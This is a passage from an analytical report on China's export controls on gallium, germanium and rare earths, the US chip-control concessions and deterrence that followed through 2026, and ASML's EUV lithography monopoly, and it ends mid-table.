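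The 2023 licensing system officially applied to every destination, and China's commerce ministry said it did not target any country. But according to customs data, exports of both metals to the United States and the Netherlands stopped when the system took effect and did not resume. The December 2024 ban therefore changed little about direct sales. Unlike the licensing system, it named the United States and held anyone, in any country, responsible for passing the materials on to American buyers. Some Chinese metal had still been reaching the United States after licensing began, with American trade data recording 1.1 tonnes of Chinese-origin gallium and 4.5 tonnes of germanium, according to Fastmarkets' *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls*.

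In November 2025, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a wider trade truce in Busan, South Korea, China suspended for a year the clause of its December 2024 order that imposed a general ban on sales to the United States. The Chinese notice suspended only that clause and left the licensing system in place, although the White House announced "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". On 24 November 2026 China extended the suspension by two months, to 27 January 2027.

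China never suspended the order's other clause, which bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms. This clause may reach well beyond arms makers. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, said in its results for the last quarter of 2025 that its American customers counted as "dual use" and that China had approved no permits to supply them. AXT was generally getting permits for Asia and Europe, however.

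Chinese data show no shipments of gallium metal to the United States between June 2023 and late 2026. China then approved one around the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to three unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026). The approved shipment was less than a tonne, about 5% of what American manufacturers use in a year.

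### Volumes and prices

How far China's gallium exports fell depends on the customs category. Wachtmeister compared average monthly exports before the controls (January 2022 to June 2023) with those from January 2024 to October 2025. Exports of unwrought gallium, the raw metal, fell by 66%, but exports of wrought gallium, which has had some further processing, fell by only 4%. In *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, Hart and Funaiole report a 94% fall between 2024 and 2025 and conclude that little Chinese gallium is reaching world markets. That conclusion is too strong for 2025, because their figure excludes wrought gallium. Argus counted 17.7 tonnes of gallium metal leaving China in the first half of that year, only 9% less than a year earlier, and 73% of it went to Japan.

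Germanium exports fell more steadily. China exported 36.7 tonnes of the metal in the first nine months of 2023, 18.8 tonnes in the same months of 2024, and 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025, by Tolcin's figures. Chinese producers made 9% more germanium in 2025 than in 2024, and their unsold stocks doubled, according to Asian Metal's *Germanium Industry Annual Report 2025*.

Both metals now cost much more outside China than inside. In February 2024 gallium cost $500 to $550 a kilogram in Rotterdam and about $300 in China, according to Fastmarkets. The gallium price outside China reached $687 in May 2025, more than 150% above its level before the controls, and a record $1,850 in April 2026. Prices in China fell or held steady. The European price of germanium rose from $3,150 a kilogram in January 2025 to $5,380 that October.

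April's record gallium price probably resulted more from China's dispute with Japan than from its dispute with the United States. China stopped shipping gallium and germanium to Japan early in 2026, and its total gallium exports fell to three kilograms in April. *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026) reports that China sent Japan 6,000 kilograms of gallium in May but still no germanium. Japanese plants refine Chinese gallium and sell some of it to American buyers, so a cutoff aimed at Japan can also hurt the United States.

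Most buyers also paid less than the spot price. European prices in 2025 peaked at more than four times their level before the controls, but American importers paid an average of $580 a kilogram that year, about a third more than in 2022. Even at the record price, the gallium that all American manufacturers use in a year, about 19 tonnes, would cost only $35 million.

### Supply through third countries

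American consumption of gallium held steady, at 18.7 tonnes in 2024 and about 19 tonnes in 2025 by Schnebele's figures, while imports of the metal more than doubled, from 11 to 25 tonnes. Manufacturers' stocks hardly changed, so the extra metal probably went to traders and other stockpilers. These figures leave out gallium that arrives inside finished wafers, magnets and LEDs. Including it could bring American use to as much as 200 tonnes a year, according to CSIS. Unlike imports of the metal, imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by about a quarter in 2025.

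China's share of American imports of unwrought gallium fell from roughly 38% in 2022 to below 5% in 2025. Hart and Funaiole found that most of the rest came from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, which produce little or no primary gallium but recover the metal from chipmaking waste. Most of the gallium in that waste originally came from China. This trade is legal under American law and hard for China to stop without also cutting off supplies to those countries.

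Some metal seems to have reached the United States less openly, through third countries. The clearest evidence concerns antimony, which is used in flame retardants and ammunition and which China banned in the same order. Between December 2024 and April 2025 the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, more than in almost the previous three years combined, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025). Neither country mines much antimony and each has a single smelter, but both had become top-three buyers of Chinese antimony.

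The evidence for gallium is one importer's account. Levi Parker, who runs the American firm Gallant Metals, said he was getting about 200 kilograms a month out of China. That would be an eighth of American consumption. He said a shipping company relabelled the packages as iron, zinc or art supplies and sent them through another Asian country. He wanted 500 kilograms but feared that larger shipments would attract attention.

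Sandeep Rao, an analyst quoted by S&P Global, said China had tolerated some of this trade while it identified which countries were re-exporting the metals. In May 2025 China began an anti-smuggling campaign involving more than ten ministries. Exporters waited over three months for licences, and Chinese shipments of germanium to Belgium, which had jumped after 2023, fell to zero. To make a ban on one country effective, China had to restrict supplies to many others, and much of the harm fell on companies in Europe and Japan.

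### What a complete cutoff would cost

USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) estimates the damage to the American economy if China exported no gallium or germanium to any country for a year. The model removes China's net exports, which were 159 tonnes of gallium and 35 tonnes of germanium in 2022, and allows stocks, idle plants elsewhere and higher prices to fill part of the gap. The rest of the world would then have 39.5% less gallium but only 5.5% less germanium, because it has larger stocks and more producers of germanium. Stocks alone could replace 58% of China's germanium exports.

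The new price follows from the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how much buyers cut their purchases when the price rises:

$$\frac{P'}{P}=\left(\frac{Q'}{Q}\right)^{1/e}$$

*P* and *Q* are the price and quantity before the cutoff, and *P*′ and *Q*′ are those after it. USGS estimated *e* at −0.53 for gallium, so a 10% price rise cuts purchases by about 5%. With 60.5% of the supply left, the price rises to about 2.6 times its old level (0.605 to the power −1.89).

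The researchers then applied the shortage to a table of what 405 American industries buy from one another, assuming that American supply would shrink in the same proportion as everyone else's. They calculated the industry outputs that would stay as close as possible to normal without using more metal than was available. In the model, each industry first cut the products that contain the metal, and the loss then spread to its customers.

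| Metal cut off | Loss of US GDP | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | $3.1 billion | $1.7–8.2 billion |
| Germanium | $0.4 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |
| Both | $3.4 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

CSIS's $8 billion figure for the cost of a gallium embargo is the top of the USGS range. The central estimate is 0.013% of American GDP, about one two-hundredth of the figure Fishman cites for losing 30% of neodymium supplies. Nearly half of the loss falls on the chip industry. Higher metal prices account for only 6% of the total loss, and the rest is lost production, because gallium is cheap but hard to replace.

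Several assumptions probably make the estimate too high for the ban China actually imposed. The model assumes that the whole world is cut off, whereas American buyers could still get metal from third countries. It also assumes that industries further along the supply chain cannot switch to other components. However, GDP is a poor measure of military harm. A single battery of THAAD, the American missile-defence system that uses the AN/TPY-2 radar, needs about 77 kilograms of gallium, according to an estimate that Hart and Funaiole cite. A delay in replacing a battery during a war could matter far more than its price implies. But 77 kilograms is less than half of what Parker said he was importing each month, so even a small amount getting past the ban could supply the raw metal for a few batteries.

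### Why American chip policy did not change

If China meant to deter further chip controls, it failed, because the United States introduced progressively tighter ones in October 2023 and December 2024. China may have discouraged other American measures that were never made public. The United States lifted a ban on selling chip-design software to China in July 2025, but that followed a deal to speed up licences for rare earths.

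The small quantities are the best explanation. Leakage reduced the harm, but even a perfectly enforced cutoff would have cost the United States only about 0.013% of GDP, and American officials regarded the chip controls as a matter of national security. Small quantities also made leakage more likely, because a few hundred kilograms of metal is easy to hide and cheap to stockpile. Hart and Funaiole describe withheld permits and a supplier, Neo Performance Materials, that lacked the scrap it needed to grow faster, but they do not mention an American factory that had to stop production.

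China's demand was also unclear. Its ministry cited national security and, later, non-proliferation, but did not name an American rule whose repeal would end the restrictions. The one-day gap in December 2024 left little doubt about what had provoked the ban, but the United States still could not tell what it would get for backing down. Any promise of relief became harder to believe in the year after the Busan truce, when China suspended the ban but still shipped no gallium. Hart and Funaiole suggest four possible reasons: a backlog of applications, real concern about military use, an advantage for Chinese makers of gallium nitride chips, and a wish to keep leverage in trade talks. The backlog explanation becomes less convincing with each month. China's approval of one small shipment around a summit best fits the wish to keep leverage. If China mainly wants to help its own industry, however,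 no American concession would bring the metal back, and the restrictions would be of little use as a threat.

A clearer demand would probably not have been enough, because defying it would have had such minor consequences. The controls were more useful in the Busan negotiations, where gallium was one item among many, because China could offer to suspend the ban while giving up almost no metal.

By late 2026 China no longer answered each chip control with a mineral control. That November, new AI-related American controls led chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan to halt some shipments to China (The News International, *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war*, 2026). Beijing had threatened countermeasures, but it extended the suspension of its export ban. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, noted that the suspension now expires at roughly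 the same time as the tariff truce (Alaska Native News, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). China now seems to be using the two metals to protect the truce as a whole.

### A signal and a rehearsal

Many analysts doubt that China expected its controls on the two metals to do great damage. CSIS calls the 2023 licensing "largely a warning shot" that showed China could hurt American defence suppliers without doing much harm to the world economy or its own. ORF America's *China's Critical Mineral Export Controls* also treats the restrictions as signalling and predicts limited harm, because American buyers need little of either metal and have several suppliers. Gracelin Baskaran, a minerals specialist at CSIS, told Inside Trade that the December 2024 ban was "highly symbolic" but exposed an important vulnerability.

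The main evidence that the controls were also a rehearsal is their design. China had passed its Export Control Law only in 2020, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the country was "just beginning" to build a control system to match the American one. With gallium and germanium, officials could practise on a market worth very little. They required exporters to identify the final users of each shipment, saw how the metal reached the United States anyway, claimed authority over resale abroad, and then organised a crackdown. When China put licences on rare earths in April 2025, and that October extended them to foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material, it was using methods it had already tried. China may not have planned this from the start, since officials could have arrived at the same sequence by fixing each weakness as they found it.

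One drawback for China was that the controls gave the United States and its allies a reason to fund new gallium plants while the shortage was still easy to endure.

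## China's rare-earth controls on the United States, 2025 to 2026

China's rare-earth controls visibly changed American policy, unlike its controls on gallium and germanium. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and within weeks car factories on three continents were running short of magnets. By January 2026 the United States had lowered its tariffs on Chinese goods and had dropped, suspended or relaxed four restrictions on technology sales to China. Analysts disagree about how much of this the rare-earth controls caused, because Nvidia was lobbying for some of the same changes and Donald Trump wanted a trade deal anyway.

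### The April 2025 licences

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced an additional 34% tariff on all Chinese goods. China's commerce ministry responded two days later by requiring exporters to get a licence to ship samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium or yttrium, or alloys and magnets containing them, to any country. The list left out neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals. But the controls still covered neodymium magnets that have to work at high temperatures, such as those in car motors, because manufacturers add dysprosium or terbium to them.

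All seven elements have military uses, which allowed China to treat them as dual-use goods under its export-control law. Samarium-cobalt magnets, for example, go into missile guidance systems. The ministry has up to 45 working days to decide on each application, so officials can pressure a buyer by asking for more documents or leaving the application in the queue.

China imposed harsher restrictions on some American buyers. In the same month, it banned dual-use exports to 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), and barred 11 others from trading with China or making new investments there. According to South Korean media reports cited by the Chinese technology-policy newsletter Geopolitechs, Chinese officials also wrote to South Korean manufacturers of batteries, transformers, displays and other equipment, telling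 them not to sell anything containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the American military or its contractors.

The timing makes the licences look like retaliation for the tariff, but China may also have wanted to keep scarce material at home. It gets much of its heavy rare-earth ore from Myanmar, where a rebel army seized the main mining area in late 2024 and imposed a 20% levy on exports. Myanmar's shipments to China in March 2025 were 89% lower than a year earlier, and the licensing began the following month. Sanderson thinks this shortage helps explain why China chose these elements. He also notes that China had built the legal framework for the controls before Trump returned to office. If he is right, American concessions would not remove one of China's reasons for the licences, and China has kept them through every later deal.

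### Stopped factories, then record exports

China's exports of dysprosium oxide fell to zero in May. Exports of magnets dropped sharply in April and May, and manufacturers in the United States, Europe and Asia ran short. Ford closed its Chicago plant, which makes the Explorer, for a week in May. Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift in Japan from late May until early June. Several European car-parts suppliers also shut down plants or production lines.

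No comparable stoppage followed the gallium controls, even after two years. The type of product probably explains the difference as much as the quantity does. Any wafer maker can use smuggled gallium, but a motor needs magnets of a particular shape and grade. Factories order these magnets months ahead and keep small stocks, so in the first weeks they had almost nothing to use instead.

Exports recovered quickly. China's total rare-earth exports grew 4.8% year on year in April, fell 5.7% in May and rose 60.3% in June, according to RSIS. Some of this swing occurred because exporters had to learn a new procedure. But the rebound also followed talks in London in June, when the two governments agreed on a framework covering rare earths and chips. By July, magnet shipments to the United States had returned to their 2024 average.

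In 2025, China exported a record 62,585 tonnes of rare earths and rare-earth products, 12.9% more than in 2024, so the controls cost Chinese sellers very little. The total doesn't show how tightly China still restricted particular elements. China shipped 333 tons of yttrium to the United States in the eight months before April 2025 and only 17 tons in the eight months after, according to FDD's *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on China. Aerospace companies were still rationing yttrium in June 2026. China was selling many finished magnets while restricting the materials that foreign magnet and engine makers need.

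### The October 2025 rules

The two governments kept talking through the summer and met in Madrid in mid-September. On 29 September, the US Commerce Department issued its "affiliates rule". The department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot buy controlled American goods without a licence. The rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations, including many Chinese subsidiaries.

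China responded on 9 October with its broadest export controls yet. It added five more rare earths to the licensing list (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), along with the equipment for processing them, certain lithium batteries and synthetic diamond materials. It also barred Chinese citizens and companies from helping foreign rare-earth projects without permission.

The most far-reaching measure applied outside China. A company in one foreign country would need a Chinese licence to export listed rare-earth goods to another if the goods met any of three conditions:

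1. They contained listed Chinese rare earths worth at least 0.1% of their value.
2. Someone had made them with Chinese technology for mining, refining, recycling or magnet-making.
3. They were themselves of Chinese origin.

Under China's rule, a Vietnamese factory selling a $1,000 magnet assembly to Germany could need Beijing's approval because the assembly contained one dollar's worth of Chinese dysprosium. The rule closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. Farrell writes on his blog, Programmable Mutter, that China was copying what the United States had done for years. But American rules based on the value of a product's contents are usually much looser, with thresholds of 10% or 25%.

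China would normally refuse licences for foreign military users and for companies on its own blacklists. It would decide case by case on goods for making or developing logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, and AI with potential military uses. The logic-chip category includes every leading AI processor. Chip factories need only small amounts of rare earths, but in many places. Lithography machines contain magnets strengthened with dysprosium, and yttrium compounds line the chambers of etching machines to protect them from corrosive plasma.

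China's April controls had put pressure on the United States mainly through the car and weapons industries. The October rules threatened the AI supply chain directly, and case-by-case review would have let China choose which chipmakers to put pressure on. It is unknown whether China could have enforced the rules. Its officials would have had to trace tiny quantities of metal through several countries, and China suspended the rules before the provisions on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December.

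Geopolitechs treats the affiliates rule as the main trigger for the October controls, though it also lists new American blacklistings, port fees on Chinese ships and sanctions on Chinese oil refiners. Sanderson calls the controls a reaction to tariffs, and RSIS points to calls in Congress for wider limits on chipmaking equipment. China can hardly have written such detailed rules in the ten days after the affiliates rule. More likely, it had them ready and used that rule as an occasion to issue them.

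Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff in reply to the October rules. On 30 October he and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April. It also promised general licences for exports of rare earths and several other minerals to American users and their suppliers, according to *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. General licences cover repeated shipments. In December China gave Ford the first of its streamlined rare-earth licences.

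### What the United States gave up

American tariffs on Chinese goods climbed to 145% in April 2025. In May, negotiators in Geneva agreed to reduce them to 30% for an initial 90 days, and the Busan deal took off another ten percentage points. Rare earths were only one reason for these reductions. China had imposed heavy tariffs of its own, and US tariffs above 100% were stopping imports that American shops and factories wanted. China also stopped buying American farm goods, counting on farm states to pressure Trump, as CFR's *Weaponizing Interdependence* describes. In Busan, he received promises on soybeans and the chemicals used to make fentanyl, as well as on minerals.

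The technology controls are better evidence of what rare earths can achieve, because American governments had long insisted that such controls were matters of national security and not for trade. Four of them changed:

| American restriction | When it began | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for Nvidia's H20 chip | April 2025 | The government agreed to approve sales in July 2025 |
| Ban on chip-design software | May 2025 | Lifted in July 2025 |
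| Affiliates rule | September 2025 | Suspended from 10 November 2025 |
| Near-total ban on chips such as Nvidia's H200 | October 2023 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

The United States dropped the first three restrictions less than six months after imposing them. It had introduced the software ban during the rare-earth dispute, when American officials were accusing China of approving licences too slowly. Dropping these measures mostly returned American policy to its position at the start of 2025, with the main limits on advanced chips and chipmaking machines still in force.

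The H200 decision went further because the H200 is much more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit within American limits. The 2023 rules had kept the H200 out of China, but the Trump administration approved sales to selected Chinese customers in late 2025, in return for a fee. A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 then ended the presumption that officials would refuse such exports, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. Sellers must show, among other things, that American customers have enough supply and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained barred from China.

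Farrell and Newman report in *The Weaponized World Economy* that members of the US administration acknowledge making concessions on chip controls so that China would ease the rare-earth restrictions "crippling" the American car industry. Farrell and Newman name the chip-design software and the H20 as the concessions. They also quote a June 2025 speech in which Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, complained that China had "cornered the market" and could hold American dependence "over our head". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July that the H20 was part of the deal over magnets.

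These admissions are good evidence, but officials had a motive for making them, because many members of Congress opposed selling AI chips to China and the sales were easier to defend if the United States had won something in return. Lutnick also gave a different reason for the sales at the time, which was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

### Lobbying and the president's wish for a deal

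Nvidia stood to gain billions of dollars from sales to China. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, was perhaps the strongest advocate in Washington of selling AI hardware there, according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026), and he had a close relationship with Trump. The US government also took a share of the revenue, which makes little sense if it allowed the sales only in exchange for magnets.

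China's own behaviour also suggests that it did not use its best leverage to obtain the H20. In the weeks before the October 2025 rules, Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's China-only chips, and customs officers were inspecting shipments to stop them, according to a *Financial Times* report that Geopolitechs cites. A government that had used its leverage that way would not normally reject the chip two months later. China may have wanted to establish that chip controls were negotiable, or it may have changed its mind, but Nvidia clearly wanted the sales more consistently than Beijing did.

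Trump's wish for a deal is harder to separate from the effect of the rare-earth controls. Farrell and Newman accuse his administration of preferring "short-term dealmaking" to long-term strategy, and because he enjoys summits, he might have traded away technology controls for soybeans alone. He met Xi three times in 2026 and gained little from it, according to analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). But the magnet shortage made going without a deal worse for him, so both explanations can be true.

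The importance of these causes varies by concession. The evidence for an exchange is very strong for the affiliates rule. China announced its October controls ten days after the rule, and each government suspended its measure for a year. In November 2026 both extended the suspensions to 10 January 2027. Lobbying by the many companies that disliked the rule would not explain the matching dates. The evidence is nearly as strong for the software ban, which the United States had imposed to use in bargaining. Rare earths and lobbying both mattered for the H20. Nvidia's influence and the fee better explain the H200 decision, which came after the truce and for which neither government announced a new Chinese concession on minerals.

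### Compellence worked better than deterrence

China successfully compelled the United States to reverse the affiliates rule and the software ban, though Schelling expected compellence to be harder than deterrence. No earlier case is as clear a success. It helped that the United States could reverse both measures with a notice or a few letters, and could present each reversal as its side of a trade. China also made a specific demand, which it had not done over gallium.

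Deterrence is harder to test because it succeeds when nothing happens. In April 2020 Xi told officials that foreign dependence on China could deter others from cutting off China's supplies, according to The Economist's *Xi Jinping's weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire*. The early record was poor, since the United States issued the affiliates rule in September 2025 even though it had already suffered the magnet shortage. It had also reportedly been holding back new technology restrictions during the talks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly promised that there would be no more. Either the Commerce Department acted at cross-purposes with the negotiators, or the administration did not expect China to respond so forcefully.

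After Busan the United States was more careful. In 2025 an interagency committee had approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the administration had still not listed them because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. This is the best example of a restriction that China may have deterred. The report, based on two unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters, describes a general wish not to raise tensions and does not mention rare earths, but rare earths were the main reason that raising tensions had become riskier for the United States.

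The United States went ahead with other measures during the truce:

- On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published BIS (2026) guidance that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Chinese AI firms may have been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). BIS said the requirement had existed since 2023.
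- In early June 2026 the Pentagon updated its list of companies that it links to China's military.
- On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centres are. The rule also requires licences for exports of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

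The November rule is the most serious failure of deterrence. Renting computing power abroad had given Chinese developers a legal way to use chips they could not import. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). More than one department seems to have been involved this time. The official announcement, BIS (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's Treasury leads the trade talks with China, so the people who best understood the risk to the truce chose to take it.

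The restrictions that went ahead mostly closed gaps in existing controls, while the one known to have stalled would have blacklisted more companies. BIS described the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around restrictions that already applied. China's threat may have made the United States reluctant to start new disputes but not to close gaps in existing controls. With so few cases, though, the pattern could be chance. Congress may also have contributed to it, since it was pressing the administration about chips reaching China and had no comparable reason to care whether one more company was on the Entity List.

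China's response to the November rule was mild. On 9 November, a week before the rule appeared, China had extended its suspension of the October controls by two months. Its commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with the rule (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*), but China left that suspension in place and soon extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium controls too. If China had threatened privately to retaliate against such a rule, it did not follow through.

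Carrying out the threat would also have hurt China. The United States would have had no reason to keep the affiliates rule suspended, and Chinese exporters would have faced higher tariffs again. Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser on China, said before the summit that China would like "to prolong this fragile stability for as long as they can". A threat to end the truce can deter an American measure that China would find worse than losing the truce. China apparently did not consider the overseas data-centre rule that harmful, and American officials may have judged this correctly.

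### The June 2026 blacklisting and the January deadline

On 22 June 2026, about two weeks after the Pentagon updated its list, China retaliated by putting two American rare-earth producers, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, on its export-control blacklist. The federal government had invested more in these two companies than in any others to reduce American dependence on Chinese rare earths. FDD puts the investment at $550 million in MP Materials and $1.6 billion in USA Rare Earth.

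Neither company depended much on direct Chinese supplies, and neither reported an immediate disruption. But the blacklisting forbids anyone in any country to pass Chinese-origin materials to them, so a foreign supplier of equipment or chemicals has to consider whether it could lose its own Chinese supplies by dealing with either company. Even if China never enforces the ban, the uncertainty could discourage some partners. The measure differs in purpose from the April and October controls, which used American dependence to obtain concessions, because it could make that dependence last longer.

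FDD declared the minerals truce over after the blacklisting. That was premature, since both governments extended the truce in November. The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

- China's October 2025 rules are on hold until 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports.
- Its April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths remains in force.
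- China has suspended its April 2025 measures against the 16 and the 11 American entities until the same January date, although Chinese companies still have to apply for permission to deal with them.
- The American affiliates rule is also on hold until 10 January, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

The Shenzhen summit left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the talks may run up to the deadline and that export controls have replaced tariffs as the main point of tension.

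### Whether the leverage will last

Each time China uses rare earths as a weapon, it gives buyers a reason to find them elsewhere. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, concludes from this that American chip controls will outlast China's leverage. He imagines both countries pushing their controls to the limit and compares them on five points:

| | China's rare earths | American chip controls |
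|---|---|---|
| Durability | The damage comes early, and high prices then pay for new mines and refineries | China cannot learn from the newest chips and tools |
| Replaceability | Other countries have ore and know how to refine it | The United States and its allies control about 90% of chipmaking equipment |
| Precision | A ban also raises costs for Chinese manufacturers | Performance limits determine exactly which chips China can buy |
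| Feedback | Each use strengthens political support for alternatives | Sales of permitted chips help to pay for the next generation |
| Sustainability | Refining causes pollution, and cleaning it up is increasingly expensive | American technology firms have ample capital |

Japan's experience after 2010 supports him on light rare earths. He also cites a sharp fall in Europe's use of Russian energy within two years of the invasion of Ukraine. On chips, he notes that smuggling filled only a small part of the gap. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, put its median estimate at about 140,000 advanced processors smuggled into China in 2024, with smuggled chips making up 6% to 10% of the country's AI computing power.

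His argument about precision is much weaker. As evidence that a ban would hurt Chinese manufacturers, he says that the Chinese price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide rose by about 40% in August 2025 after a shipment disruption, but China's April controls covered neither element. Restricting exports of a material tends to lower its price in China, because metal that exporters cannot sell abroad stays on the home market. Yttrium, as the Japanese case showed, became far more expensive outside China than inside. Licensing is also at least as selective as a performance limit on chips, since it has let China supply Ford while refusing military contractors, and sell Japan light rare earths while withholding heavy ones.

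The American controls have also been less steady than the comparison implies. They depend on allied governments and on whoever is president, and in 2025 a few months of magnet shortages led the United States to loosen some of them. Camba treats the H200 sales as part of a deliberate design to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. That may be so, but he also credits the controls with keeping advanced technology out of China. If restricting a chip and selling it both count as signs of strength, almost nothing the United States does could count against his view.

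Those who expect China's leverage to last emphasise industrial policy over geology. China's dominance of refining and magnet-making comes from a long-term strategy, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and since the 1990s the government has merged hundreds of rare-earth firms into large state groups. Finding ore elsewhere does not replace this industrial capacity. China can also hurt new competitors without restricting exports. When it raised its production quotas in 2023 and 2024, prices fell and projects elsewhere became less profitable. Its tax system also favours domestic magnet makers, which get back the 13% value-added tax on their raw materials when they export magnets. Foreign magnet makers that buy Chinese oxide get no such refund. Lynas has estimated that magnet makers outside China pay 13% to 20% more for Chinese material.

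China is vulnerable too, because it imports more rare earths than it exports and the rebels who control most of Myanmar's mines could again interrupt its supply of heavy rare earths. RSIS argues that overusing the controls would erode China's leverage and that Beijing knows this, which would explain why it has eased them whenever talks made progress. This restraint could make the leverage last longer than Camba expects. His forecast assumes that China uses the controls fully, but it has mostly kept exporting magnets at prices that give foreign buyers little reason to pay for alternatives.

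Camba expects the new mines and refineries to reduce China's advantage substantially by the early 2030s if they open on schedule, though he accepts that dysprosium and terbium will take longer than the light rare earths. He may well be right, but a shortage of advanced chips slows China's AI developers over years, whereas a shortage of magnets stopped car factories within about two months. An American government therefore has to get through the first months of a cutoff before its longer-lasting advantage is of much use. Stockpiles would help with that sooner than new mines. Camba notes that Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets for their electric and hybrid cars, several times what a manufacturer would have needed to keep producing through the shortage of spring 2025.

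## The Netherlands and ASML's lithography machines

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines is tighter than China's hold on rare earths, but the Netherlands, whose economy is about one twenty-fifth the size of America's, is far more exposed to retaliation than China is. Since 2019 American governments have pressed the Dutch to keep ASML's machines out of China and have got most of what they asked for. In 2026 the Dutch began to resist more openly, over an American bill, the MATCH Act. They have still not publicly threatened to withhold EUV machines from anyone but China.

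### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine can print only so finely in a single exposure. The limit, known as the Rayleigh criterion, is

$$d=k\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here *d* is half the distance from one line to the next in the tightest repeating pattern, and *λ* is the wavelength of the light. The numerical aperture, *NA*, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. Engineers can reduce the factor *k* with better masks and lighting, but not below 0.25. A DUV immersion machine uses 193-nanometre light. A film of water between the lens and the wafer raises its *NA* to 1.35, so the lower limit on *d* is about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV machine has an *NA* of only 0.33, but its 13.5-nanometre light lowers the limit to about 10 nanometres.

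Chipmakers can get past the DUV limit by splitting one dense layer into several exposures, each slightly offset from the last. Chinese plants use this technique, called multiple patterning, to make AI chips without EUV. It is slow and ruins more chips, and each exposure must align with the previous one to within a couple of nanometres. Engineers call the alignment error overlay, and governments later used overlay to decide which DUV machines China could buy.

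An EUV machine needs fewer exposures, but its light is very hard to produce and direct. Two laser pulses hit each droplet of tin. The first flattens the droplet, and the second, which is stronger, turns it into a plasma that gives off the light. Mirrors direct the light onto the mask, a reflective plate that carries the circuit pattern. More mirrors then shrink the image and project it onto the wafer.

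Each mirror has a coating of extremely thin layers and reflects at most about 70% of the light. After ten mirrors and the mask, only about 2% is left (0.7 to the power 11). The light source therefore has to be very powerful, and even a small flaw in the mirrors can noticeably reduce the light that reaches the wafer.

### Why only ASML makes it

ASML's monopoly traces back to 1996, when Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for EUV research and Intel formed a consortium to continue the work. ASML and Zeiss started their own in 1998. The two consortia merged a year later with the support of Intel, which wanted a wider choice of suppliers. According to Dylan, tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. ASML received a licence to make EUV machines, and in 2001 it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which also had a licence. After that, no other lithography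 company had access to the American patents.

Turning the patents into a working product took many more years and, by some estimates, tens of billions of dollars. Much of the resulting knowledge is not written down. ASML's engineers work with the machines in customers' factories and learn by doing jobs such as replacing the wiring around the tin nozzle. A rival would need this experience as well as the designs.

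Other methods of printing fine patterns have not caught up with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Canon has invested for years in nanoimprint, which stamps the circuit onto the wafer, but the stamps wear out too quickly for leading-edge production. China's own EUV programme is still far behind ASML's.

### American and German parts

ASML designs and assembles the machine but depends on other countries for some of its most important parts:

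| What ASML needs | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
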